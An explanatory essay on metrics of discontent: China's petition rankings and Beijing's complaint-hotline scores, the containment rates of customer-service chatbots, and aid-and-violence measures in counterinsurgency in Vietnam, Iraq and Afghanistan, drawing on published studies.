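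Suppose the project costs each household 10,000 yuan, and households' petitioning costs are spread evenly between 0 and 5,000 yuan. If everyone petitions, success is certain, and even the most reluctant household expects to gain 10,000 − 5,000 = 5,000 yuan. The government offers it that much to drop out. When only half the households are left, the chance of success is one half, and petitioning costs the most reluctant one 2,500 yuan. It expects to gain 0.5 × 10,000 − 2,500 = 2,500 yuan, so it accepts that amount. The last household has almost no chance of success and settles for almost nothing. The average payment is 2,500 yuan, a third of what it would be if the government bought everyone off at once (7,500 yuan).

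All the households are now quiet, but on average each is still 7,500 yuan worse off than before the project. Gui and colleagues call this "silent anger". If a few new petitioners appear with their own grievance, everyone who joins them is more likely to succeed. Households that have already taken money then have a reason to petition again, and each one that does encourages the next. The cheapest way for the government to prevent this is to pay the newcomers at once, and a zero-petition target backed by the one-vote veto gives local officials a strong incentive to do so.

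When petitions count against officials, a threat to petition is valuable even to someone with no valid claim. In the model, a trader who knows that a court would reject his case against a business partner threatens to petition instead. Officials who fear for their records press the partner to pay, or contribute to the payment themselves. Other people then learn that they can get money by threatening to petition.

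The model assumes, among other things, that citizens do not negotiate with one another, but Li and colleagues report cases that resemble it. One soldier threatened to leave for Beijing whenever he needed money, though the army was not to blame for his fall, which happened while he was spying on women in a shower room. A Henan man accepted compensation and signed an agreement to stop petitioning, then began petitioning about how officials had treated him during his earlier campaign. His second complaint may have been valid, since pacification can create new grievances.

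Officials had an interest in calling petitioners greedy, so the scale of the problem is hard to judge. One Party secretary told Li and colleagues that he accepted the State Bureau's estimate that 80% of petitioners were reasonable. Paying the loudest petitioners encourages them to keep being loud. Hou and colleagues suggest officials could avoid this cycle by settling claims through a fair and transparent process, so that other villagers could see what a claim was worth and would moderate their demands.

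### Successful petitions and official reforms

Some petitions succeed. Li and colleagues cite political scientist Xi Chen's study of 644 cases, in which petitioning at a high level made a "procedurally effective response" 13.8 times more likely. Such a response falls short of redress, and the odds could still be poor. In 2004, four petitioners from Sichuan visited 23 ministries over compensation for a dam and received one formal reply, in which the ministry said it had no jurisdiction. Still, if petitioning never worked, local officials would have had less reason to fear it, and the central government would have lost a way to learn about their misconduct.

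The central government also curbed some of the practices its own rules had encouraged. Dui Hua cites 2013 reports that the state petition office had stopped ranking provinces that March. In December the government abolished re-education through labour, which had allowed police to send petitioners to camps for up to four years without trial. Hou and colleagues note that regulations in 2014 prohibited detaining petitioners in black jails. A Party resolution that year called for bringing petitioning within the rule of law.

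Not all local governments followed. In May 2013, the Party secretary of Hefei, a provincial capital, proposed a monthly ranking of his own. Leaders of the two worst districts or counties would have to attend a disciplinary talk, and those who stayed at the bottom for three months could lose their posts. A newspaper columnist whom Dui Hua translated observed that officials would have a motive to intercept petitioners even without rankings, because most petitions are complaints against local governments.

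Feng and Zeng argue that some local authorities replaced black jails and labour camps with the criminal courts. They collected 92,494 published judgments from 2014 to 2018 on the vaguely defined crime of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". They compared the 2,314 cases in which the charge arose at least partly from petitioning with an equal number of other cases from the same provinces and years. After adjusting for the type of offence, mitigating and aggravating circumstances and other factors, they found that petitioners spent about nine weeks longer in detention before trial, against an average of 30 weeks for all defendants in the sample. Petitioners also received longer sentences. Courts gave probation to 23.6% of petitioners, compared with 44.5% of the other defendants.

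The timing of detentions is harder to explain by the offences themselves. Detentions of petitioners rose sharply in the two weeks before a military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2015, but detentions of other defendants did not. Of 64 petitioners detained in the week before the parade, 26 faced charges over acts more than two months old, and eight over acts from the previous year. Of the petitioners detained in the same week of other years, police had detained 73.8% within four weeks of the alleged offence.

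No court in the sample convicted anyone for petitioning alone, and some defendants had harassed officials or damaged property. Petitioners' offences may also have been more serious in ways the judgments do not record, which would explain some of the longer sentences. It would not explain as well why officials treated months-old offences as urgent just before a parade. Judges and prosecutors told Feng and Zeng that most petitioners stop after a criminal sanction, so a prosecution reduces the petition count whether or not anyone investigates the original complaint.

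In May 2022, joint Regulations on Petitioning Work from the Party's Central Committee and the State Council replaced the 2005 regulation. Responsibility still lies mainly with local authorities, and a group may still send no more than five representatives. Superiors must assess petition work every year, emphasizing whether cases are resolved promptly, locally and lawfully, and the results still count in officials' appraisals. On paper, officials should now gain by settling cases, not only by having few petitioners.

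It is unclear whether practice in 2025 and 2026 has followed the new rules. Feng and Zeng's judgments end in 2018 and their interviews in 2020, before the rules changed. Hefei gives reason for caution, because its Party secretary also defended his ranking as a way to get problems resolved locally. Much depends on who decides whether a case is resolved. For online petitions and telephone hotlines, many local governments now ask the complainant.

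## What happens when complaint handling is scored?

In January 2019, Beijing's leaders began ranking the city's streets and towns by how well they dealt with complaints. Residents who ring 12345, the government's non-emergency hotline, may get a call back asking whether the problem was fixed and whether they are satisfied. Under the petition rankings, local officials did best when nobody complained. The hotline score rewards them for handling complaints well, and complaints are harder to hide because the city answers the phone and keeps the record. But the score also rises if callers say they are satisfied even though nothing has changed.

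### One complaint in Beijing

*Temporal governance and accountability costs of Beijing’s digital citizen request system*, by Habich-Sobiegalla, Zheng and Pluemmer, follows one case through the hotline's software. The paper changes the names, dates and clock times but keeps the intervals between events. Mr Wang, as the paper calls him, rang at 10:02 one morning in November 2021 to report rubbish dumped at a factory gate. The operator picked a category from a list of more than 2,000 and sent the case to the district, which passed it to the town. It appeared on the town's screens at 10:07, and the town accepted it at 10:11. Officials inspected the site the next day, and village representatives cleared the rubbish and began to watch the spot more closely.

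Mr Wang heard the result by phone. He said he was satisfied and, five seconds later, that he was very satisfied. The software stored the recording as proof. One hotline employee checked the recording against the town's report. Another then called Mr Wang and asked, from a script, whether the department had contacted him, whether it had resolved the issue, and how satisfied he was.

The answers give each street or town a response rate, a resolution rate and a satisfaction rate. Officials have a deadline of two hours for sudden or collective emergencies, 24 hours for failures of water, electricity, gas or heating, and seven days for most other requests. Complicated cases get 15 days, which can be extended to 30.

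In the first two years, the score was the plain average of the three rates. *“Honor List” and “Shame Roll”* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a township that responds to every caller, resolves 83.2% of cases and satisfies 80.5% of callers, which scores 87.9. By 2021 the city was weighting the rates. A hotline employee told Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues that timely response counted for 20% of the score on ordinary requests. On requests about the pandemic, the employee said, it counted for 40% and satisfaction for only 20%.

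The weights matter because responding to a caller is easier than solving the problem or satisfying the caller. Suppose a street answers every caller on time but solves only half of the problems and satisfies only half of the callers. It would score 66.7 under the plain average, 60 under the 2021 weights for ordinary requests, and 70 under the pandemic weights, which give resolution 40%. The same work scores highest under the pandemic weights because they give response more weight than the other two formulas do.

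Each month the city's Party secretary names the ten best and ten worst of 343 streets and towns. In one week, the Party secretary of a low-ranked street had to explain himself in six interviews with district officials. Scores are so close together that officials find it hard to stay in the top 100. One township official reported about 600 cases a month. If the hotline called back all 600 callers and the score were a plain average, each caller who answered "no" on both resolution and satisfaction would lower the township's score by about 0.11 points, perhaps enough to drop it several places. A single persistent caller can therefore matter a good deal, whether or not the complaint has merit.

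The city also still counts complaints. A daily report to the municipal Party committee lists the ten streets and towns with the most requests. When the township with 600 monthly cases appeared on that list, its Party secretary had to meet the district's discipline inspectors and the organization departments that manage officials' careers. The same official said that resolving one person's grievance often prompts others to complain. Resolving grievances may therefore raise a town's monthly score but also move it up the daily list of places with the most requests.

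### The official figures

The results are excellent by the government's measure. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Putting People First for a Better Life Together* (2022) reports that the resolution rate rose from an initial 53% to 94%, and the satisfaction rate from 65% to 95%. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (2025), the hotline handled 24.195 million petitions and complaints in 2024, with a resolution rate of 96.7% and a satisfaction rate of 97%. In April 2026, an opinion piece published by the state broadcaster CGTN credited the city government with rates of 97.3% and 97.7%.

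These rates are hard to interpret. They come from an organization that grades its own subordinates, and the hotline calls back only some of its callers. On one day in February 2019 it received close to 12,000 calls and made 2,160 follow-up calls. Callers may also hesitate to criticize officials who can identify them. The town in Mr Wang's case received his surname and phone number, and local officials can look up more. The hotline can withhold a caller's details from the district, though, for example when the complaint accuses local officials.

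The figures also combine different kinds of requests, which the hotline sorts into consultations, complaints, suggestions and emergencies. A question about how to renew a permit is much easier to resolve than a dispute over a demolished house, so a rise in easy questions can raise the overall resolution rate even if officials treat each type of request as before. If the official rate applies to all 24.195 million requests, the 3.3% left unresolved amount to about 800,000 in a year.

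The improvement may still be real. A large rise in a self-reported rate is weak evidence of it, but people who study the hotline have also recorded what officials did.

### Evidence of real repairs

*From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response* (Li, Zeng and Liu, 2026) compares the years before and after the reform, using 42 interviews and more than 60 hours of observation. In 2017, a resident rang the hotline repeatedly for two weeks about a blocked storm drain. The district bureau and the local office each said the other was responsible, and nobody cleared the drain until her story spread on social media. In 2018, a pothole on a busy road went unrepaired for nearly two months while several agencies passed responsibility to one another. After the reform, in spring 2020, the hotline's software sent a report of leaking sewage to the responsible agencies within hours. A team then assembled within an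 hour and arranged to have the pipe replaced. All of this happened within half a day.

The score made it harder for offices to pass complaints to one another. The software assigns a lead office to each case and places the case on the record of every department involved, so a bureau that delays also lowers its own rates. In one meeting, a street director projected the figures onto a screen in front of the district's leaders and told a bureau chief that the bureau's missing inspection report was lowering the street's score. Before the reform, a street director would have had little power over a bureau. According to municipal data, joint handling resolved 42% of cases that needed several agencies in 2017 and 78% in 2022. The average time to resolve a complaint fell from more than 20 days to fewer than five.

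Some officials began looking for problems before anyone called to complain. In June 2019, one district sent teams to inspect air-conditioner drains in residential compounds to reduce summer complaints. City leaders choose a set of common problems each year and assign departments to them. Broken and missing street lamps were among the first. If the lamps now work, complaints about them have fallen because the problem was fixed.

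Li, Zeng and Liu's institution gave them access to meetings closed to outsiders, but that access may have made them more sympathetic to the reform. Their comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the score, because at about the same time Beijing introduced new software, gave streets more authority over city departments, and made complaints a political priority.

Wei and colleagues isolate the effect of the ranking better. They used ten months of scores, between March 2019 and April 2020, for the 333 streets and towns that existed at the time. Those that only just fell into the bottom ten should otherwise resemble those that only just escaped it, so a difference between the two groups' scores the next month is probably due to public shaming. The researchers estimate that entering the bottom ten raised the next month's score by about 4.4 points. Entering the top ten had no clear effect on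 the score, but streets and towns that did so improved their rank by about 36 positions less than they otherwise would have.

Shame therefore changed what officials did, but the study doesn't show which methods they used. In a month they could clear a drain, or they could phone the previous month's unhappy callers and plead with them. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that scores are not themselves a socially desirable outcome, and that astute officials may find ways to raise them in the short run.

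Li, Zeng and Liu warn about quick fixes that close a case within seven days without addressing its cause. They also describe the hotline's failure in autumn 2022, when residents called about lockdowns and access to medical care. Street officials could do nothing about either because they had not set the policy. Nor can they resolve complaints about school admission decisions or the demolition of housing that the city considers illegal. Hotline staff call many of these demands "unreasonable", a label that covers both mistaken complaints and valid complaints about a policy, but local officials must still deal with them. If a complaint is really about the city government, local officials who want a good score can only explain, console or wear the caller down.

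### What happened to 861 petitions

Beijing asks callers whether their problem is solved. Hu, Gong and Zhao (2025), in *Mechanical Responsiveness*, instead read officials' written replies. They collected 861 petitions that a district government published online between 2022 and 2024, and sorted them by what the government had done. The district, which they call F District, has about 1.12 million people and lies in one of China's largest cities. Members of the public could rate the government's handling of each case from 0 to 100.

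| What the government did | Petitions | Share of all petitions | Petitions with a rating | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered and solved the problem | 269 | 31.2% | 95 | 92.1 |
| Answered and processed the claim, without necessarily solving it | 325 | 37.8% | 166 | 62.3 |
| Answered only | 267 | 31.0% | 148 | 31.3 |

The first row includes a petition from a resident who reported rubbish on a riverbank. The water bureau inspected the site and had it cleared within seven days. A Mr Ruan complained that work at a nearby factory had cracked his walls and caused a leak. Officials visited his house, decided that they could not accept his complaint, and suggested that he go to court. Hu and colleagues count his complaint as processed. The last row includes a petition from people who asked the government to remove chemical plants whose gases were making residents ill. Officials replied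 that a peasant housing project was on hold and thanked them for supporting the Party and the government.

The district nevertheless had an annual completion rate of 91%. An official in its petition office explained that completion usually means following the procedure for telling petitioners the outcome, while resolution means meeting their demands. He said officials always reply, even when they cannot solve the problem, and that in such cases "we can only do it perfunctorily". The reply about the housing project would therefore count towards the completion rate as much as the cleanup of the riverbank.

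The number of solved cases somewhat overstates how many grievances the government redressed, because it includes answered inquiries. Of the 861 petitions, 116 were inquiries, such as how to apply for health insurance for a newborn. Officials fully answered 86.2% of these, or about 100. The government solved about 169 of the other 745 petitions, or 23%. It solved 32% of petitions about the environment, the largest group, and 10% of those about transport.

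### Why completion misled and ratings did not

Completion depends almost entirely on the office that reports it. A petition office can write a reply in an afternoon, but it has no power to make another department close a factory or pay for a lift. Superiors punish officials who miss the seven-day deadline on the district's complaint app, but the content of the reply, Hu and colleagues write, "is another matter". An official who cannot solve the problem will therefore still send a reply before the deadline.

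The public raters had no deadline and could read the complaint beside the reply. They gave an average score of 92 when the government solved the problem and 31 when it merely answered, which is roughly what a good measure of redress should do. The ratings also distinguished between replies that counted equally as completed.

The ratings are still far from a perfect measure. People rated only 409 of the 861 petitions. They rated 35% of the solved cases but 55% of those that the government only answered, which suggests that people are more likely to rate bad replies. The average rating is about 58. It would be about 62 if every petition had received the average rating for its row, so in this sample the bias makes the government look slightly worse.

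The district's choice of what to publish probably makes it look better. It withheld petitions that were sensitive, personal or closely related to collective action, and it rarely published disputes over relocation or unfinished housing, which are often the hardest to settle. A national rule required local governments to publish at least 30% of their petitions each year, but publication stopped counting in their reviews in 2024, and the number of posts dropped sharply. The raters were also not necessarily the people who had complained, so the figures do not show how satisfied the petitioners were.

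A government can also leave a petition unsolved without failing to redress a grievance. Some residents wanted an underground station near their homes, which no district office could promise. An honest explanation of why the government will not build one can be all it owes them. The stock reply in these cases was that the government would take the petition "as a reference for our work", which explains nothing. A low rating may reflect a reply like that, but it may also come from someone who understood a good explanation and still wanted the station.

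F District's 31% and Beijing's 97% measure different things. Beijing's figure covers millions of requests and relies on callers' answers, while F District's covers published petitions, which more often concern disputes with the government, and relies on researchers' judgment. The comparison shows how much a success rate can depend on who defines success and which cases are counted. After F District introduced the complaint app, its response rate rose, but so did the number of people who took their petitions to a higher level of government, which also supports the researchers' judgment.

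### What happens to the staff

Scoring also changes how officials treat people they could help. In June 2023, more than 30 migrant workers in F District petitioned over unpaid wages. Officials found that the workers' employer owed money to more than 130 people, and in mediation he agreed to pay within ten days. One worker demanded payment within five days. Ms Fang, a new receptionist at the petition office, explained the agreement to him, and he insulted her and reported her to the disciplinary commission for her attitude.

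Her superiors spoke to her and used the case as a warning to other staff, although the mediation had worked. She told Hu and colleagues that officials should not be too sympathetic to petitioners and should be "cold and neutral". Superiors need to hear complaints about officials because they can reveal real contempt. But if superiors punish staff for every complaint, fair or not, staff are safest saying little and keeping conversations short. Petitioners then get a worse hearing and may be less willing to come back.

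### When a caller gives up

Companies score complaint handling too, and they often want to spend less on answering customers. The *deflection rate* is the share of customers who would have contacted staff but whom the company steers elsewhere, such as to a help page or chatbot. The *containment rate* is the share of conversations with an automated system that end without a transfer to a person. Definitions vary between companies, but both rates can include cases in which nobody solved the customer's problem.

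Suppose 1,000 customers contact a phone company's chatbot about an overcharge. The chatbot refunds 400 of them, 350 give up, and 250 reach a member of staff. The containment rate, which is the share of customers who never reach staff, is 75%, although the chatbot helped only 400 people. The company could improve the chatbot so that it refunds 100 of the people who would have needed staff. Or it could hide the option to speak to someone, so that those 100 give up instead. Either change would raise the containment rate to 85%.

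Suppose the 350 people who gave up try again the next day and give up again. The company has now had 1,350 conversations and transferred 250 of them, so containment rises from 75% to 81%. The chatbot hasn't helped anyone else, but the rate rises because every conversation that ends without a transfer counts as a success, including a repeat attempt by someone who gives up again.

Counting repeat contacts is better, because a customer who comes back probably still has a problem. But customers who have given up are also silent, so a company that treats silence as resolution makes the same mistake as before. A survey at the end of the chat misses everyone who left before the end. Beijing's hotline makes follow-up calls, so it can reach people who have stopped trying.

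Companies can profit from making complaints difficult. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) models a company with two levels of customer service. Staff at the first level can offer only limited compensation, and a customer who wants more has to spend time and effort to reach a manager. Suppose the first level can offer $20 and reaching a manager takes time and effort worth $50 to the customer. A customer overcharged by $60 would get only $40 more from a manager, so she accepts the $20, while a customer owed $200 would get $180 more and persists.

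The company has kept $40 that it owed the first customer without refusing her claim. This is discouragement, in the sense used for the water authority. Dukes and Zhu also show that a company might want some friction for a better reason, to screen out people with illegitimate claims. But friction is a poor test of honesty, because it may stop an honest customer who works two jobs and let through a dishonest one with a free afternoon.

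Chatbots let companies add this kind of friction at little expense. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's report *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023) estimated that about 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. It described customers stuck in "doom loops", in which the chatbot repeated unhelpful answers and offered no way to reach a person. The report drew partly on complaints to the bureau, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. It also doesn't establish that banks built the loops on purpose. As with the water authority's long form, a company that keeps whatever lowers its costs can end up with them without intending to.

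Newer AI agents can issue refunds and change orders as well as talk, which makes genuine redress cheaper too. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025, its chief executive said that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. This is one company's account of itself, but Klarna had a commercial reason to notice the damage because its customers can leave, whereas residents with a complaint about their town's only water authority can't switch to another.

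Some legislators now require companies to offer customers help from a person. In December 2025, Spain passed a law that bars large companies from relying only on automated customer service and sets standards for how quickly they must answer the phone. Since June 2026, European Union rules on financial contracts sold at a distance have given consumers a right to human help when a seller uses online tools such as chatbots to explain the contract.

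Such a right makes it harder to contain callers by trapping them. It does less for a customer who reaches a person with no authority to pay, the situation Dukes and Zhu describe. To help that customer, the law would have to cover what that person can do or how the company decides the claim.

### When software rewrites the complaint

Software can also change a complaint before an official reads it. An angry resident might ask an AI model to make a message clearer and more polite, or a government might build this feature into its website. The official might then understand the problem better but give it lower priority because the message sounds less urgent. This could matter on a hotline like Beijing's, where software or an operator assigns each case an urgency level. A street official there told Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues that residents had already learned to phrase complaints to get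 a faster response.

A complaint can be rewritten politely and still show how serious the problem is. For example, a polite message can state that sewage is coming into a child's bedroom, and may do so more clearly than an angry one. Rewriting may also help people who struggle to write to officials.

The risk is greater in an office with hundreds of other complaints and a deadline. When two messages seem equally urgent, a civil servant worried about the office's score may unfairly deal first with the one whose writer sounds likely to make trouble.

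## Did aid win hearts and minds in counterinsurgency?

Armies that fight insurgents also measure discontent, partly by counting attacks. In Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, American commanders and aid officials paid for wells, roads and clinics, hoping to win over civilians and reduce the violence. As with petitions, the count could fall because the government had dealt with what people resented, or because something else had kept them quiet.

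### How services are supposed to reduce violence

"Hearts and minds" is the theory that a government can defeat insurgents by giving civilians services, protection and fair treatment. Insurgents live among civilians, and some of those civilians know who the insurgents are and where they hide their bombs. The army has more firepower but cannot use it well without that information. In 2006, a Shia sheikh in the Iraqi city of Tal Afar told Sunni colleagues on the city council that the fighters "don't pop up from the ground" and that some of those present knew them.

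In one version of the theory, the government addresses people's grievances and they repay it with support. Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011), in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, develop a version that requires less. In their model, civilians compare life under each side. Government control brings them services worth *g* but costs them *n*, which represents how much they prefer the rebels. Rebel control brings no services and exposes them to rebel violence, which costs them *v*. They inform on the rebels if

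*g* + *v* > *n*

Suppose *n* is 5, *v* is 2 and the services are worth 2. The left side is 4, so civilians stay silent. If the government raises the value of services to 4, the left side becomes 6 and civilians inform on the rebels. Soldiers can then find the rebels more easily, and rebels who expect this to happen attempt fewer attacks. But *n* is still 5, so if people prefer the rebels because of a grievance, the government has gained their cooperation without redressing that grievance.

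The government in this model doesn't value civilians' welfare and provides services only to reduce violence. Berman and colleagues call this an extreme assumption, though they think it may fit an occupying power. They also assume that the government withholds services from areas the rebels control. American practice was similar. The Army's counterinsurgency manual advised officers to ensure that defying the government had "an economic price". In a 2010 survey of 210 people in Afghanistan with authority over small military aid projects, 61% said they would halt a project if local support for anti-government groups increased.

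The model also implies that, in a war like Iraq's, the government should spend more in districts where it expects more violence than in peaceful districts with equally bad water. Some Chinese officials similarly steered welfare towards likely protesters.

### Attitudes, attacks and territory

Officials and researchers judge these programmes by what civilians say about the government, the number of attacks, and which side controls the territory. All three measures can improve while a grievance remains. Suppose a district governor has seized a village's grazing land, and several families help the insurgents as a result. An aid agency then digs the village a well.

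Villagers speak better of the government when an interviewer visits, perhaps because they are grateful for the well, hope for a second one, or distrust the interviewer. Attacks fall because one family, afraid of losing the project, tells soldiers where a bomb is buried. The army stations troops in the village and marks it on the map as government territory. The well would have redressed a complaint about water, but the villagers' complaint was about the land, which the governor still has.

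Attack counts also depend on who is there to record them. Berman and colleagues used military reports from Iraq that included violence against civilians only when American forces were present, so the reports greatly undercounted sectarian killings. A valley controlled by insurgents can also look peaceful in the figures if no soldiers enter it, because the insurgents have no soldiers to attack.

### Rating hamlets in Vietnam

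In 1967, the United States and South Vietnam set up the Hamlet Evaluation System to track rural security. American district advisers used their own judgment to grade each hamlet from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions, so the United States hired a consulting firm to design a more objective version (Dell and Querubin 2017, *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*). From July 1969, advisers and their subordinates answered 169 monthly and quarterly questions about security, politics and the economy. They worked with South Vietnamese district and province heads and drew on hamlet visits and interviews with residents.

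A computer turned the answers into a grade. It started with all five grades equally likely, then used Bayes' rule to give more weight to the grades that made each answer more likely. Suppose an adviser reports no guerrillas in a hamlet this month, and the program assumes that this answer is given for 90% of A hamlets, 70% of Bs, 50% of Cs, 30% of Ds and 10% of Es. The probabilities of the five grades become 36%, 28%, 20%, 12% and 4%. With five points for an A and one for an E, the expected score is 3.8, which rounds to 4, a B. The real system did this for 19 groups of questions and combined the rounded scores into one grade.

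The assumed probabilities came at least partly from military officers. For one group of questions, the designers surveyed field officers, whose answers varied widely, then dropped the outliers and averaged the rest.

The advisers who supplied the answers also had a reason to show progress. David Donovan, who watched the process during his tour, wrote in a memoir that overworked advisers rushed the answers or left them to subordinates, and inflated them over time. Dell and Querubin reply that his experience may not have been typical and that scores tended to get worse over the period they study. That counts against steady, widespread inflation, though honest scores might have fallen further. The historian Gregory Daddis puts more of the blame on people who relied on summary statistics without working out what they implied for policy.

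The pressure was more dangerous when it applied to the count of enemy dead, which parts of the armed forces treated as an important measure of success. The count included civilians as well as insurgents. A 1970 report by the Army's general counsel found "a certain inescapable logic" in accusations that emphasizing the count led troops to break the rules of engagement.

### What bombing did to the hamlets

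Hamlets that scored 4.49 and 4.51 on one group of questions were practically the same, but the computer rounded one down and the other up, which could change the overall grade. Air planners saw only the overall grade, which they used along with other information to choose targets, and hamlets just below a cutoff were more likely to be hit. Dell and Querubin could therefore compare similar hamlets that were bombed to different degrees. As a check, they looked at a 1969 pilot in which the computer calculated scores that were never sent to planners, and found no effect.

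Bombing strengthened the insurgency. Compared with no strikes, an average amount of bombing raised the probability that a village had a communist guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points. Across the sample, 38% had one. Bombing also raised the probability of an insurgent attack on local forces, officials or civilians by 9 points. The probability that the local government collected taxes fell by 25 points, and access to primary school fell by 16 points. The damage lowered the hamlet's next security score, which made further bombing more likely.

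Data on some of these outcomes come from the evaluation system, so advisers might have reported differently on bombed hamlets. But separate military records and opinion surveys show similar patterns. The estimates apply to places that planners bombed because of a low grade and may not hold for strikes based on detailed intelligence.

Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The Army relied on raids and heavy firepower in one region, while the Marines in the other placed small units in communities and built schools, roads and hospitals. Hamlets on the Marines' side received more of the public services that the Marines targeted and suffered fewer attacks, and their residents thought better of both the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. Other differences between the two forces may explain part of this. The comparison also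 cannot show whether the Marines did better than no intervention at all, and the Army was an easy standard to beat given the effects of bombing.

Even accurate hamlet grades could not have shown whether South Vietnam would survive. A book review in War on the Rocks notes that the South Vietnamese government collapsed in 1975 under a conventional attack from the North.

### Small projects in Iraq

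The Commander's Emergency Response Program gave American officers money for small projects that met local needs and, they hoped, protected their troops. Berman and colleagues compared spending under this and two much smaller programmes with attacks on Coalition and Iraqi forces in Iraq's 104 districts from 2004 to 2008. Districts that received more money had more attacks, which the researchers think is because commanders spent where they expected violence. They therefore looked at whether attacks in a district fell when spending there rose from one half-year to the next.

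The study found no clear effect of aid spending on attacks from 2004 to 2006. In 2007 and 2008, each extra dollar per resident was associated with 1.59 fewer attacks per 100,000 residents over half a year. Over the whole period, attacks averaged 58.6 per 100,000 residents and spending averaged $10.56 per resident. At the 2007–2008 rate, average spending would have prevented about 17 attacks per 100,000 residents, or 29% of the average.

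Over the five years, an extra dollar per resident spent on projects of up to $50,000 was associated with 5.3 fewer attacks per 100,000 people, compared with 0.8 fewer for larger projects. Officers needed less approval from distant superiors for small projects, so they could make more use of their local knowledge. Other reconstruction spending, which was far larger, showed no sign of reducing violence.

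However, the aid money was not assigned at random. In 2007 the United States sent more troops to Iraq and moved many of them from large bases into neighbourhoods, and either change could have reduced attacks. Berman and colleagues tried to account for this by adjusting for earlier trends and using large projects as a rough indicator of troop strength. But violence in Sunni areas had started to change before the new strategy went nationwide. In Anbar province, local leaders had decided in 2006 to share information with the security forces.

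Berman, Felter and colleagues later found in *Modest, Secure, and Informed* that aid in Iraq reduced violence more when projects were small, troops were numerous and development experts were available. This fits the information theory but also suggests that aid worked best alongside force. Because the main study counts attacks on soldiers and police, it doesn't show that residents became safer.

### Village grants in Afghanistan

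Afghanistan's National Solidarity Programme provides a better test because researchers chose at random which villages would join first. Each participating village elected a council with equal numbers of men and women and received $200 per household, up to $60,000. The council consulted residents and chose projects such as drinking water, irrigation canals and roads. In each of ten districts, researchers sorted 50 villages into similar pairs and randomly picked one of each pair to join in 2007. The others had to wait until after a final survey in 2011.

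*Winning Hearts and Minds?* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2016) reports that, in the short term, villagers in the programme felt better off and thought better of the government, but security in and around the villages did not noticeably change. The decision to keep or cancel the programme could therefore have depended on whether the people in charge were judged by opinion surveys or by attacks.

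*Can Development Programs Counter Insurgencies?* (2025), by the same researchers, finds that across the full trial the programme reduced violence and increased support for the government in the interior of the country, but increased violence in villages near Pakistan. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Development programs in war zones* (2025), the interior result covers eight districts and lasted four years, while the border result covers two districts. The researchers argue that interior insurgents were mostly local men who needed their neighbours for food, shelter and information. Many fighters near the border came from outside and could retreat to Pakistan, so they could attack projects without worrying about losing local support.

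Random selection makes it likely that the programme caused the difference between villages in the same district, but it cannot show why the border districts differed from the others. The researchers tested ethnicity, opium production and initial violence as explanations and rejected them, but with only two border districts, something else about those places could be responsible. Their account has also changed, since a 2012 version, *Winning Hearts and Minds through Development?*, found benefits in general but none where violence had been high at the start. The trial also left out the southern provinces because they were too dangerous, so it provides little evidence about the areas where commanders most wanted aid to work.

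### When aid brings attacks

A large programme in the Philippines also increased violence. The government ran it with World Bank loans and, as in Afghanistan, communities chose the projects. In *Aid Under Fire* (2014), Crost, Felter and Johnston compared municipalities that were barely poor enough to take part with those that barely missed the cutoff. The eligible municipalities had considerably more conflict casualties. As Dell and Querubin summarize the explanation, insurgents may sabotage a programme when they expect it to weaken their support.

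If this is right, attacks can rise because aid is meeting people's needs. An official with a target for reducing attacks would then have a reason to cancel a useful programme or move it somewhere the insurgents wouldn't oppose it.

The effect of aid also seems to depend on who controls the area. Renard Sexton's *Aid as a Tool against Insurgency* (2016) found that military aid in Afghanistan reduced violence in districts where pro-government forces had a secure presence, but increased it in contested ones. Insurgents in contested districts can still punish people who cooperate with the government. Commanders who send aid to these districts to win them over may be sending it where it does the most harm.

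Aid can also create grievances. After interviews in Afghanistan, Child (2017) argued in *We Don't Need No Education* that a foreign occupier's projects can increase discontent and violence when residents object to them on ideological grounds. Nearly everyone wants the water from a well, but some parents may object on principle to a school built by a foreign army.

### Grievance met, cooperation bought or insurgents waiting

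When attacks fall after aid arrives, the government may have met a grievance. In the invented village, the governor would have returned the grazing land, and families would have stopped helping the insurgents because they no longer had that reason to. The calm should then continue after the aid money ends, and probably after the garrison leaves.

Alternatively, the government may have bought cooperation. The family that reported the bomb still wants its land, but doesn't want to lose the well. Berman and colleagues model this kind of exchange. It can save lives, including those of villagers, but villagers lose this reason to cooperate when the money stops.

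The insurgents may also be waiting for foreign troops to leave. If they expect that to happen within two years, they can hide their weapons, let the agency finish the well and avoid losing fighters until then. Or they may have moved to the next district and continued their attacks there. Either could happen without any change in villagers' opinions.

In *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?* (2020), Jason Lyall, Yang-Yang Zhou and Kosuke Imai report an experiment in Kandahar, in southern Afghanistan, that randomly offered 2,597 young people vocational training, a cash payment, both or neither. Training alone improved their livelihoods but hardly changed which side they supported. Cash alone briefly raised support for the government, then left more sympathy for the Taliban than before. A survey taken just after the payments would have made cash alone look like a success.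 People who received both training and cash still supported the government more about eight months later.

The Iraqi results fit the explanation that aid bought cooperation at least as well as the explanation that it redressed grievances. Attacks fell most when soldiers lived close to the people receiving aid and could respond to what they heard, but the study doesn't measure whether people's grievances changed. It also can't rule out that insurgents were simply waiting for the Americans to leave, although that would make it hard to explain why small projects worked better than large ones.

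The best evidence that aid met grievances comes from the interior villages of Afghanistan, where residents chose what to build, economic conditions improved, and the effects lasted for years. Lack of water or a road was probably a real grievance for many of them. The grants could not have done as much for a village whose main complaint was a corrupt police chief, and one could not tell the difference from the number of attacks. Research on other aid in Afghanistan is less encouraging. Glubzinski (2019), in *Risk and Commitment*, summarizes earlier studies as finding that aid reduced violence less than it did in Iraq, did not improve Afghans' views of how well their government worked, and made no difference in the long term.

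### Counting what the money bought

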